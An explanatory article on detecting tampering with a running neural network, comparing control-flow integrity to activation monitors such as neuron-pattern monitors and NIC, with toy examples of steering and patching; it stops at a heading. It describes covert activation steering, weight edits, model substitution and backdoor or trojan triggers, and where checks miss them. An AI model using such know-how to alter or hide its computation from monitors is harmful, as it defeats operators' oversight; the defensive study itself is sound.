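# Detecting tampering inside a neural network's computation with runtime integrity checks

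## What does it mean to tamper with a neural network while it runs?

A neural network takes an input encoded as numbers, such as a sentence, and multiplies and adds those numbers in a fixed series of steps to produce the numbers that become its answer. What each step does depends on the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. Anyone with a known good copy of the weights can compare it with the stored file to check that they are intact. But a running network also produces many intermediate numbers, which exist only briefly in a processor's memory, and someone with access to the machine can change those without touching the file.

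A runtime integrity check tests whether a computation went as it should, either during the run or just after it. Ordinary software has had such checks for years. One example is control-flow integrity, a defence that lets a program jump only to destinations its own structure permits. Whether anything similar can work for a neural network depends on what a run consists of and who can interfere with it.

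### A forward pass in two numbers

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers and uses the result to compute which token is likely to come next. One run from input to output is called a forward pass, and any value or vector that a layer computes during it is called an activation.

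A transformer layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something from that vector and adds the result back on:

h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l))

Here h(l) is the vector after l layers, and f is the next layer's computation, which differs for every layer. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call h(l) the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself. Layers read from it and write to it by addition. Anything a layer or an outsider adds stays there unless a later layer deletes it. The stream may have hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

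*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes out the two parts of f individually. An attention module moves information between tokens, and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the stream in turn.

This is easier to follow in a toy network with one token, a stream of two numbers and two layers.

- The stream starts as h(0) = (1, 2).
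- Layer 1 doubles the first number and adds that to the second. It contributes (0, 2), so h(1) = (1, 4).
- Layer 2 subtracts 3 from the second number and, if anything positive is left, adds it to the first. It contributes (1, 0), so h(2) = (2, 4).
- The output is "yes" if the first number is larger than the second, and "no" otherwise. Here it is "no".

The final vector is the starting vector plus every layer's contribution: (1, 2) + (0, 2) + (1, 0) = (2, 4). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for a network with any number of layers.

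### Steering and patching

Steering means adding a chosen vector to the activations during a forward pass to change the model's behaviour. It replaces H with H + αv, where H is the residual stream at some layer and token, v is the vector and α is its strength. A common way to get v, described by Barez and colleagues, is to average the activations over examples of a wanted behaviour and subtract the average over examples of an unwanted one. Vectors can also represent topics. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) built topic vectors from the difference between the activations for a prompt such as "Tell me about London" and those for a set of 152 neutral words, then added them about two thirds of the way through the network.

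Steering the toy network just after layer 1, with v = (1, −1) and α = 2, changes the stream from (1, 4) to (3, 2). Layer 2 then computes 2 − 3, which is negative, so it adds nothing. The final vector is (3, 2), and the output flips to "yes".

The input and the weights are unchanged, and both layers applied their rules correctly. The steering added (2, −2), but the final vector differs from the vector from the untampered run by (1, −2), because layer 2 computed its output from the altered second number. A real network may have dozens of layers after the point of interference, all computing their outputs from altered values.

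Patching means replacing activations in one forward pass with activations from another. Suppose the same network also runs on the input (4, 1). Layer 1 gives (4, 9), layer 2 gives (10, 9), and the output is "yes". If we patch only the first number from this run into the original run after layer 1, the stream changes from (1, 4) to (4, 4). Layer 2 then adds 1 to the first number, so the final vector is (5, 4) and the output is again "yes". Each number in (4, 4) came from an untampered run, but the pair occurred in neither run.

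Researchers patch a network to find out which parts of it matter for a given behaviour. They choose a measure M of the output and subtract its value in the patched run from its value in the normal run. In the toy network, M is the first output number minus the second. It is −2 in the normal run and +1 in the patched run, a difference of −3, so the patched number clearly matters to the answer.

Steering can change activations far more than a change of prompt does. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compares steering and patching on the same two models, a Qwen model putting verbs into the past tense and a Llama model translating English into Spanish. It defines a natural change as the difference in activations between a prompt that demonstrates the task properly and one with its examples shuffled. The steering vectors that worked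 were 77 times as long as the median natural change in the Qwen model and 26 times as long in the Llama model. Steering at the natural size did very little. Patching at a single layer also did little, giving less than 2% of the gain from patching at that layer and all later ones. Steering this large may be easy to detect, but the researchers chose both settings because steering worked strongly there, and milder steering may change the activations much less.

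In another experiment, Shih and colleagues trained models to write down the state of a small puzzle after each move. They then changed a model's internal representation of one written state but not the text, so a reader would still see the correct state. The edit changed a 16-dimensional part of a 3,584-dimensional stream. In two versions of the puzzle, the model applied the next move to the altered state on 80% and 91% of test items, compared with about 2% for edits of the same rank elsewhere in the stream.

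Anyone who knows h(0) and the rule for layer 1 can tell that (3, 2) is wrong, because the rule can only give (1, 4). Someone checking a real network often knows neither, and even untampered runs can differ in their last digits from one machine to another.

### Who can change a running computation

Tampering means any unauthorised change to the activations, weights or arithmetic of a running model. That includes accidents, since nobody authorised those either.

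Serving software loads a model onto processors, passes requests to it and sends the text back, so it can reach the input, every activation and the final choice of token. It can also go wrong without an attacker. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three such failures in August and September 2025. A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. A server misconfiguration corrupted output from three models for between a few days and about a week. A compiler bug affected a fourth model, Claude Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks. The compiler bug was in the step that selects the most likely next tokens, which comes after the last layer, so a check confined to the residual stream would have missed it.

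An attacker who breaks into this software gains the access it has. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes how a compromised gateway library (the layer that forwards requests to different model providers) can put malicious code in the path of every request, and how a stranger can steal or poison the models on an inference server that has no password. A compromised gateway alone gives access only to requests and replies, while code on the inference server is much closer to the activations. Attackers can also use the extra files distributed with a model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that a malicious adapter, a small add-on set of weights, can change behaviour while the base weights stay unchanged, and that a model repository can include code that runs when the model loads. The survey recommends signatures and hashes for such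 files. These are worth having, but they check the files that go into a run and don't cover the computation during it.

The provider, the company that runs the model and sells access to it, has access to the whole system, while the customer normally gets only text. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines model substitution, in which a provider covertly answers with a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. The substitute may be the same model compressed, with its weights stored less precisely. A provider can also make the switch for only a fraction of requests, which a customer could not detect from any single response.

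There is evidence that some resellers do something like this. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to pass requests on to well-known models. They found 17 of them in use across 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the services, and 11 (45.83%) failed a test that tries to identify a model from its answers. On one set of medical questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through the shadow services. Zhang and colleagues note that identification from answers is probabilistic, and a failure doesn't prove which model was behind the endpoint. A check on internal consistency may also miss a substitution, because the wrong model can still run its forward pass correctly.

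The attacker may be an insider rather than the whole company. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) notes that a person with privileged access can change configuration files, the model's parameters (its weights) or the model itself. Such a person may also be able to switch off any check that runs on the same machine.

Memory faults can alter a running network without access to the model's software. A flipped bit changes the weight or activation it belongs to. Bits occasionally flip by accident, but attackers can also flip them deliberately. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports that deliberately flipping bits in the memory of NVIDIA graphics processors cut the accuracy of machine learning models by up to 80%.

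Anyone with write access to a model's weights can tamper with it by editing them. Tools such as ROME, which Barez and colleagues survey, make a small change to one weight matrix so that the model gives a different answer about a particular fact. They can be used to correct an error or to introduce one. An edited weight affects every later run that uses it, whereas steering lasts only as long as somebody keeps adding the vector. After the edit, each layer still applies its rule correctly, so the tampering can be detected only by comparing the weights with the originals or the computation with what the original model would have computed.

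Finally, many changes to activations are authorized. Operators can steer a model to make it less sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they want to hear), and researchers steer models in safety evaluations, usually on the unstated assumption, as Fonseca Rivera and Africa note, that the model cannot detect the steering. Both have the same access as an attacker on the inference server and perform the same arithmetic, so H + αv looks the same whether or not the change was approved. A check can at best establish that a change took place, and someone must then look up whether it was on the list of permitted changes.

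Published work already treats activations as an attack surface, most explicitly Xu, Abaimov and colleagues (2025), in *Steering in the Shadows*.

### Hostile inputs leave the computation correct

Many attacks on language models involve no tampering. The attacker controls only the input, perhaps a request worded to get past the model's training to refuse, and the model processes it exactly as its weights specify.

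Suppose someone feeds the toy network the odd input (5, −5). Layer 1 gives (5, 5), and layer 2 adds 2 to the first number, giving (7, 5), a "yes". Every step is correct, but the activations look unusual compared with those of everyday inputs. When both input numbers are positive, the first number after layer 1 is always smaller than the second, but here the two are equal.

An exact invariant, such as the rule h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l)), holds in every untampered run, while a statistical invariant holds in nearly all of them. An example of a statistical invariant is "the first number is smaller after layer 1" in a network whose inputs are nearly always positive. The hostile input satisfies the exact invariant but breaks the statistical one. Barez and colleagues describe monitors that use activations from normal behaviour as a baseline and flag outliers. Such a monitor could raise an alarm over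 a strange prompt in an untampered run. An operator might welcome the alarm, but it would not be evidence of tampering.

### Probes, thresholds and two kinds of error

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on labelled examples to read one property from a network's activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a score. A probe's accuracy can be misleading, so a standard precaution is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and compare the two. Even a good probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, and the network may not use it. This limitation matters less when the probe is used to raise an alarm than when it is used to explain the network's behavior.

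Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of a model with a hidden bad behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. The study's probe was the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on another, and these prompts did not need to mention the trigger or the behaviour. The probe separated triggered from normal runs with an AUROC above 99%, which means that a random triggered run scored higher than a random normal one more than 99 times in 100. Nobody had interfered with those runs either, since the trigger was part of the input and the model had learned the behaviour in training.

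The check flags a run when its score reaches a chosen threshold. For example, a hand-made probe for the toy network could subtract the second number from the first after layer 1. The untampered run (1, 4) then scores −3, the steered run (3, 2) scores 1 and the patched run (4, 4) scores 0. A threshold of 0 catches both tampered runs but also flags (5, 5), an untampered run that scores 0. Raising the threshold to 0.5 removes this false alarm but misses the patched run, and no threshold on this probe can separate (4, 4) from (5, 5) because their scores are equal.

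Two rates describe how a check does at a given threshold. The detection rate is the share of tampered runs that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of untampered runs that it flags. With invented counts for 100 tampered and 1,000 untampered runs:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered runs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Untampered runs | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. Each rate uses only its own row. Neither means much without the other, because a check that flags everything has a 100% detection rate but also a 100% false positive rate.

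Detection and false-alarm rates also depend on what counts as one run. *API-TAIL* (2026), which detects substituted models from their text alone, had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% on 26 services that had not substituted models. When a tenth of the answers came from a cheaper model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. But each verdict covers a batch of 200 requests, so these rates are not directly comparable to those of a check that tests each forward pass separately.

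## What is control-flow integrity, and how far does a neural network resemble a program?

A processor normally executes a program's instructions in the order they are stored in memory, but some instructions make it jump elsewhere. In a direct jump, the instruction contains the destination address. In an indirect jump, the processor fetches the address from memory or from a register (a small store inside the processor) when it jumps. Attackers usually target indirect jumps because they can change the destination without changing the program. For example, if a program copies an input into a space that is too short for it, the excess overwrites whatever comes next in memory, which may be an address the processor is about to jump to.

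*Control-Flow Integrity* (Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, 2005) introduced the rule of the same name, abbreviated CFI. The rule requires execution to stay on a path through a control-flow graph made before the program starts. The graph has a node for each stretch of instructions and an edge for each legal jump. Developers can get the graph by analysing the source code, by analysing the compiled program, as Abadi and colleagues did, or by recording what the program does when it runs. A tool can verify direct jumps in advance because their destinations never change, so only indirect jumps need a check while the program runs.

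### A function pointer with three legal targets

Suppose an image viewer has a separate function for each of three file formats. When someone opens a file, the viewer stores the address of the matching function in a function pointer, and a later instruction calls whatever function is at that address. With simplified addresses, the program might look like this:

| Address | Contents | Label |
|---|---|---|
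| 1000 | start of open_png | 17 |
| 2000 | start of open_jpeg | 17 |
| 3000 | start of open_gif | 17 |
| 4000 | start of delete_file | none |

A tool has added the labels, one at each legal destination of the indirect call. The viewer only ever calls delete_file directly, so that function needs none. The tool also inserts a check just before the indirect call:

1. Copy the address from the pointer into a register.
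2. Read the label at that address.
3. If the label is 17, call the function. Otherwise, stop the program.

The check fails if an attacker overwrites the pointer with 4000, or with 2050 in the middle of open_jpeg, because neither address has label 17. But if the user opened a PNG file and the attacker changes the pointer from 1000 to 3000, the check passes and the viewer treats the file as a GIF. The check confirms only that the destination is one of the three permitted ones, not that it is the right one for this file.

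Step 1 matters because if the check and the call each read the pointer from memory, an attacker could change it between the two reads.

The permitted set is often larger than the program needs. Burow and colleagues give an example in a survey also called *Control-Flow Integrity* (2016). One branch of their program always calls a function named foo and the other always calls bar, but a simple analysis of the code may permit both functions in both places. LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, groups functions by the types of value they take and return. A call to a function that takes an integer and returns a pointer may therefore go to any function of that type, and a large program can have many, as Houy, Kreyssig and colleagues point out in *A Practical Guideline and Taxonomy to LLVM's Control Flow Integrity* (2025).

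### Returns have one right answer

The call in the image viewer is a forward edge of the graph. When the function finishes, the processor returns to the code that called it. This return is a backward edge. The processor gets the location from a return address, which programs keep in a part of ordinary memory called the stack. So returns are indirect jumps too, and attackers can redirect them.

Labels work less well for function returns. In an example from Abadi and colleagues, a program calls a sorting function from two places. Both places are legal destinations for the return, so both get the same label. The labels don't stop the first call from returning to the second place, because a fixed graph cannot record which call came last.

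A shadow stack limits each return to one destination instead of a set of allowed ones. It is a second copy of the return addresses, kept in memory that the rest of the program cannot write to. Abadi and colleagues' version takes the return address directly from the protected copy. Other versions compare the two copies and stop the program if they differ.

Processor makers have since built both kinds of protection into hardware. For forward edges, the processor raises an error if an indirect jump lands anywhere other than on a special marker instruction. For backward edges, it maintains the shadow stack itself. A patch series on the Linux kernel mailing list, *riscv control-flow integrity for usermode*, lists the equivalent features on Intel, Arm and RISC-V processors.

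### What CFI assumes and what it costs

Abadi and colleagues assumed a strong attacker, who can change anything in the program's data memory at any time. Even then, they argued, the attacker can never make the processor execute a single instruction outside the graph, and they proved this for a simplified machine. The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The label values appear nowhere else in the program's code.
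- Nobody can rewrite the code while it runs, since an attacker who could do that would simply delete the checks.
- The processor refuses to execute data as if it were code.
- The registers that the check uses are out of the attacker's reach.

A shadow stack and a table of legal targets also require that their own memory be protected. Windows keeps its table in read-only memory guarded by the kernel (the core of the operating system), according to McGarr (2025) in *Out Of Control KCFG And KCET*. Abadi and colleagues acknowledged the risk of relying on such conditions, writing that "assumptions are often vulnerabilities", and they left hardware faults out of their analysis.

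They also noted that CFI cannot stop every attack, even when every condition holds. It would not have stopped Nimda, a computer worm that got programs to misread an input and launch something dangerous along a path that CFI allows. It would have stopped the other exploits they studied by hand, and none of the attacks in a suite of 18 tests got past it. Attackers later found ways around several deployed versions.

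The original scheme slowed 11 benchmark programs by 0 to 45%, and by 16% on average. With a shadow stack, the average was 21%. These programs spent nearly all their time calculating, and Abadi and colleagues expected a smaller slowdown on servers that spend much of their time waiting for data.

CFI is now in everyday use, though not everywhere. In the Windows version, Control Flow Guard, a process shuts itself down if it is about to make an indirect call to an address that is not in the table, according to a 2025 post on a Microsoft developer blog. McGarr dates Control Flow Guard to Windows 8.1. Android has supported CFI in its kernel since Android 9, with negligible overhead, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Control flow integrity in the kernel*. The project's companion page, *Control flow integrity*, adds that CFI is on by default for a set of system components on Arm64 devices.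 Linux already supported shadow stacks for ordinary programs on Intel-type and Arm processors, and the *History log of /linux/arch/riscv/kernel/usercfi.c* records that Linus Torvalds merged the RISC-V version in February 2026.

Houy and colleagues found that CFI adoption was patchy on Linux and that support in Chromium and Firefox was limited. Part of the reason is that CFI can break programs even when there is no attack. Old code sometimes calls a function through a pointer of the wrong type, which works well enough without CFI but fails a CFI check. Android's documentation tells driver developers to expect such failures and fix them. For debugging, Android provides a permissive mode that prints a warning instead of halting the system.

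### A network's path is fixed, and its data are not

CFI could make the software that serves a language model harder to hijack, but it would not protect the activations. Activations are data, and CFI does not prevent an attacker from changing data as long as every jump remains legal, so someone could steer the model on every token without violating CFI.

A program takes different paths for different inputs, and an attacker gains control by forcing it onto a path the attacker chooses. A standard transformer, however, performs the same operations in the same order whatever the text is about, so an attacker has almost no path to divert. Its answers differ only because the numbers in those operations differ.

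But because the sequence of operations is fixed, the weights and the residual stream for every token at one layer determine the only correct state for the next layer. We need every token because attention moves information between tokens. The toy network in state (1, 2) has one legal next state, (1, 4), while the image viewer had three legal destinations. In this respect, a step between layers is more like a return than a call through a function pointer.

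A shadow stack obtains the correct return address with very little work, by copying it when the call happens. Checking a layer requires calculating the correct output, and the obvious way to do that is to run the layer again. Repeating every layer roughly doubles the work of a forward pass, whereas the CFI check in the image viewer only compares two short numbers. Some researchers therefore look for tests based on checksums, which need less computation.

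The check must also compare what each layer receives with what the previous layer produced. In the steered toy run, the stream changed from (1, 4) to (3, 2) after layer 1 had finished. Layer 2 received (3, 2) and correctly left it unchanged, so a check of layer 2's processing alone would find nothing wrong. Similarly, the CFI check has to use the same copy of the address as the call.

### "Determined" means determined up to rounding

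Computers store these numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 disappears in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

Thinking Machines argues that such differences come mainly from changes in batch size, rather than from processor cores finishing in random order. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the processor adds numbers. Each user's activations therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. If the server receives exactly the same set of requests twice, the forward pass gives exactly the same numbers both times.

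Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how much the activations of three models changed when the same texts were run at different batch sizes. He divided the length of the difference between two activation vectors by the length of the vector itself. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the typical difference at the end of the prompt was 1.3% for a Llama model, 1.0% for a Qwen model and 0.5% for a Gemma model. In float16, which keeps three more binary digits, it was about an eighth as large for Llama and Qwen. In 32-bit arithmetic, nearly all of those two models' prompt activations were identical to the last bit.

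The error also grew little with depth. It was typically only 1.6 times as large in deeper layers as in the third, so a check late in the network needn't be much more tolerant than an early one. Steering changed the toy network's (1, 4) by 69% on the same measure. Real steering can be far weaker, and a change of half a percent could easily be mistaken for rounding error in bfloat16.

Rounding matters more once the model starts generating text. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the two runs then process different texts. In Khatri's bfloat16 runs, changing the batch size altered the first generated token in 2.1% of cases, and by the twentieth token 25% of the pairs of runs had different tokens. Comparing two runs layer by layer therefore requires feeding both the same tokens.

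A checker can require exact equality if the model, software and processor are all fixed and the routines add in the same order at every batch size. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, expect this to be rare in practice because providers use a mixture of processors and software, so they set a tolerance from trusted runs on acceptable equipment. The checker then depends on a threshold again and can raise false alarms or miss changes, but it still compares each result with the correct one for that particular input.

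### Experts are the nearest thing to a jump

In mixture-of-experts models, different tokens can take different paths through the network. Many of these models' layers have several small networks, called experts, in place of a single MLP. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The router's choice looks a lot like an indirect jump with a list of legal targets.

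In a mixture-of-experts model, the weights and the current state determine which experts process a token, except when two experts are nearly tied and rounding can decide between them. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a system for training such models, gives the example of a token sent to experts 2 and 7 in one piece of software and to experts 2 and 8 in another. A rule modelled on the image viewer would accept either pair, since every expert is a legal destination. A rule that required the correct next state might reject an honest run, because a different expert can produce a very different output.

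Near-ties are common. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the same text through the same 30-billion-parameter model on two software engines. About 10% of the router choices differed, and 94% of the tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. When they recorded the choices from one engine and reused them in the other, a measure of the mismatch in output probabilities fell by half, to nearly the level of a model without experts. This suggests that the switches between experts caused most of the extra mismatch.

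Some mixture-of-experts models limit how many tokens an expert can take at once, so which expert processes a token may depend on what other users are asking at the time, as Karvonen and colleagues note. For such a model, one user's activations and the weights are not enough to determine the next state, even without rounding error.

### Exact checks and statistical checks

An exact check tests whether the present state follows from the previous one, while a statistical check tests whether it resembles the states of normal runs. Either check can flag a state that the other passes, as the toy network shows. There, the exact check compares the state after layer 1 with what layer 1 should have produced from the actual input, and the statistical check applies the earlier rule that the first number is smaller than the second.

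| State after layer 1 | How it came about | Exact check | Statistical check |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | Normal run on (1, 2) | passes | passes |
| (3, 2) | Steering | fails | fails |
| (4, 4) | Patching one number | fails | fails |
| (4, 9) | Patching both numbers | fails | passes |
| (5, 5) | Untampered run on the odd input (5, −5) | passes | fails |

The fourth row is a problem for any statistical check that looks at one state in isolation. The state (4, 9) is normal, since the network produces it for the input (4, 1). It is wrong here only because the input was (1, 2).

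Statistical checks are also linked to CFI. *Ptolemy* (2020) compares the most important neurons in a forward pass to the stretches of code that a program runs, and a 2019 system had already built invariant checks on a similar analogy. For each class of input, such as pictures of cats, Ptolemy merges the important neurons from many correctly classified examples into one "class path", which it uses to detect hostile inputs. A class path resembles a control-flow graph made by recording a program in use. Such a graph contains only the behavior that was recorded, so a new, harmless input may not match it.

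A statistical check is attractive because it needs only the present state and a stored description of normal states. An exact check needs the previous state, the correct weights and enough computing power to recompute the present state. If someone has edited the weights and the checker uses the edited copy, every step will pass. The checker's copy of the weights therefore needs the same protection as the program code in CFI, as do a statistical check's probes and thresholds.

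That protection is harder to provide here than it was for Abadi and colleagues, who assumed an attacker could change data but not code. An insider with full access to an inference server can change both. An attacker who flips bits in a graphics processor's memory exploits a kind of hardware fault that Abadi and colleagues excluded.

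## How did the first invariant checks for neural networks work?

Two early statistical checks, from 2018 and 2019, examined the activations of image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. Their developers worried about unfamiliar pictures and pictures designed to fool the network, and did not edit activations directly in their experiments. Other researchers have since applied the same approach to computations that had gone wrong.

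### Recording which neurons fire

A layer in these networks consists of neurons that each produce one number. Many layers end with a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Layer 2 of the toy network did this when it added only the amount above zero. A neuron fires when its number is positive.

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, used the pattern of firing neurons to warn that a network's input was unlike its training data. They had self-driving cars in mind, and one of their examples is a scooter that a network classifies as a car. To build the monitor, they ran the training pictures through the trained network again and stored, for each class, the pattern of every picture that the network classified correctly. When a new picture arrives, the monitor compares its pattern with those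 stored for the class the network chose. It measures the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two patterns differ, and raises a warning if the nearest stored pattern is too far away.

Suppose a layer has five neurons, and the stop signs in the training data produced the patterns 11010, 11000 and 10010, where 1 means that a neuron fired. The monitor allows a distance of 1. The network has classified each of these new pictures as a stop sign:

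| Activations | Pattern | Distance to nearest stored pattern | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.1, 0.4, 0, 3.0, 0) | 11010 | 0 | accepted |
| (1.8, 0.9, 0, 2.2, 0.3) | 11011 | 1 | accepted |
| (0, 0, 1.5, 0, 2.7) | 00101 | 4 | flagged |
| (210, 40, 0, 300, 0) | 11010 | 0 | accepted |

The activations in the last row are 100 times those in the first, but the monitor accepts them because a pattern of ones and zeros doesn't record their size. Later monitors store the range of values each neuron normally takes, according to the tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023).

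The allowed distance works like the threshold on a probe. Cheng and colleagues tried three distances on a 40-neuron layer of a network that classifies handwritten digits. The network misclassified 1.19% of the test digits.

| Distance allowed | Digits flagged | Flagged digits that the network had misread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% |

Multiplying the two percentages in each row gives the share of all digits that were both flagged and misread. The monitor caught about 69% of the network's mistakes at distance 0, but only about 16% at distance 2. Even at distance 2, the network had read two thirds of the flagged digits correctly. For traffic signs, where the monitor covered only stop signs, the share of pictures flagged fell from 32.92% at distance 0 to 4.58% at distance 3.

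The set of accepted patterns grows quickly. With 40 neurons, one stored pattern and all those within distance 2 of it make 821 patterns. Cheng and colleagues stored the set as a binary decision diagram, a compact chart of yes-or-no questions. Lookups in the diagram are fast, but it becomes impractical beyond about 200 neurons. For larger layers, they suggested monitoring only the neurons that most influence the answer.

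Every warning means that the pattern lies outside the stored set. That guarantee could help with safety certification, but the digit results show that an unfamiliar pattern is often harmless.

### NIC's two kinds of invariant

*NIC* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2019), short for neural-network invariant checking, is a method for detecting adversarial examples, which are pictures that an attacker has altered to make a classifier get them wrong. The alteration may be too slight for a person to notice.

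NIC took its analogy from CFI. A standard network has almost no path for an attacker to divert, but Ma and colleagues found something like one in the ReLU, which is an "if" statement. Whether a neuron fires is like which branch a program takes. They call the way the firing neurons in one layer lead to those in the next "provenance", and they compare an attack that changes it to hijacking a program's control flow. An attack can also leave the usual neurons firing but give them unusual values, which they compare to corrupting a program's data. NIC uses provenance invariants to detect the first kind of attack and value invariants to detect the second.

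In slides for a talk on NIC, Ma and colleagues show the difference with two layers of four neurons each:

| Picture | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal 1 | (20, 30, 0, 0) | (40, 20, 0, 0) |
| Normal 0 | (0, 30, 40, 0) | (30, 60, 50, 0) |
| Altered picture with unusual values | (10, 10, 10, 10) | (10, 11, 9, 10) |
| Altered picture with an unusual sequence | (22, 34, 0, 0) | (28, 54, 46, 0) |

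The picture in the third row looks like neither digit in either layer, so checking one layer is enough to catch it. In the fourth row, layer 1 looks like a normal 1 and layer 2 looks like a normal 0. Each layer would pass a separate check because only the combination is wrong, as with the state (4, 9) in the toy network.

A value invariant is a one-class classifier for a single layer. It trains on only one kind of example, in this case the layer's activations on normal pictures, and learns a boundary around them. It then scores how well a new activation fits with them.

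Provenance invariants are harder to build because they cover two neighbouring layers at once. One layer in the networks that Ma and colleagues used had 802,816 neurons, so joining the activations of a pair could produce a vector of about 1.6 million numbers, too many to learn a useful boundary from. They therefore trained a probe on each layer to predict the picture's class, leaving the original network unchanged. Each probe outputs a probability for every class, so with ten digits to choose from, the probes reduce two neighbouring layers to 20 numbers. The provenance invariant is a one-class classifier that learns which pairs of probe outputs normal pictures produce.

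Ma and colleagues explain this with a network that tells birds, bats and dogs apart. An early layer detects features such as beaks, feathers, fur and teeth, and the next layer detects broader ones, such as two wings or four legs. Birds and bats both have wings, so a normal picture can look like a bat at the early layer and a bird at the next. The pair (bat, bird) is therefore acceptable, as are (bat, bat) and (dog, dog). A picture that looks like a dog and then a bird is very unlikely to be normal, so (dog, bird) gets a low score.

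For each new picture, NIC works as follows:

1. The network classifies the picture as usual, and NIC reads the activations of every hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output).
2. The value invariants score each layer.
3. The probes produce a provisional classification at each layer, and the provenance invariants score each neighbouring pair.
4. A final one-class classifier takes all these scores and decides whether to flag the picture.

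According to *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* (2024), a network with R hidden layers needs 2R − 1 invariants (R value invariants and R − 1 provenance invariants) plus the final classifier. A network with 20 hidden layers therefore needs 40 classifiers.

All of these checks learn from normal pictures only. As in CFI, the defender describes what is allowed and does not need a list of known attacks. Detection depends heavily on the quality of that description. On one digit network, classifiers with straight boundaries caught 22% of the pictures from one attack, while those with curved boundaries, which NIC uses, caught all of them.

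### What NIC caught, and with which invariant

Ma and colleagues tested NIC with 11 attacks on 13 classifiers, using 100 altered pictures for each combination of attack and classifier, except for a few combinations that were impractical. The classifiers worked on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, and larger, more varied photographs from ImageNet.

| Dataset | Detection rate | False positive rate | Extra running time |
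|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 2.5–3.8% | 3–4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91–100% | 3.8–4.2% | 8–9% |
| ImageNet | 89–100% | 7.2–15.9% | 18–28% |

The many perfect scores are slightly less impressive than they look, because a check that misses 3% of altered pictures would still catch all 100 about one time in 20. The false alarms on ImageNet are a bigger problem, because NIC flagged up to about one in six normal pictures. Ma and colleagues attributed this to the size and variety of the pictures.

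They also ran each kind of invariant separately, with the following detection rates on ImageNet. In the two CW attacks, the attacker wanted the network to choose the class after the correct one in the list.

| Attack | Provenance invariants only | Value invariants only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM: slight changes to very many pixels | 30% | 99% | 100% |
| CW0: large changes to a few pixels | 100% | 29% | 100% |
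| CW2: a small total change | 84% | 90% | 96% |
| DeepFool: the smallest change it can find | 81% | 53% | 90% |

Changing nearly every pixel disturbs the values throughout the first few layers, where the value invariants easily detect it. The provenance invariants are weak there because early layers contain only simple features, and a probe cannot predict the class well from them. Changing a few pixels leaves most values in a layer normal, but the few disturbed neurons cause different neurons to fire in later layers, and the provisional classification changes abruptly.

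Using both kinds of invariant also combines their false alarms. In this comparison, the provenance invariants flagged 5.8% of normal pictures and the value invariants flagged 1.4%, while the complete system flagged 7.2%, the sum of the two. The rates also added up in the CIFAR-10 comparison, where 2.6% and 1.2% became 3.8%.

One of the 11 attacks, the trojan attack, comes closer to tampering. The attacker retrains part of the network so that a small patch on any picture makes it output a particular class. Ma and colleagues applied NIC to a face recognition network with 2,622 possible names, which an attacker had trained to output "A.J. Buckley" whenever the patch was present. For a patched photograph of Mark Pellegrino, the probe at layer 17 gave Pellegrino a probability of 0.87, but the probe at layer 18 gave Buckley 0.93. In normal photographs of Pellegrino, both probes give him a high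 probability, so the patched photograph clearly violated the provenance invariant for this pair of layers.

An exact check using the altered weights would have passed this run, but NIC flagged it because the sequence was unusual. Ma and colleagues acknowledge, however, that NIC cannot distinguish a network with a trojan from one that is just easy to fool.

In nearly all these tests, the attacker did not know about NIC. It performed much worse in a separate test against an attacker who knew about it. Later detectors such as *NeuroTrace* (2026) extend the idea of provenance by representing a whole run as a graph.

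### The 2021 retest

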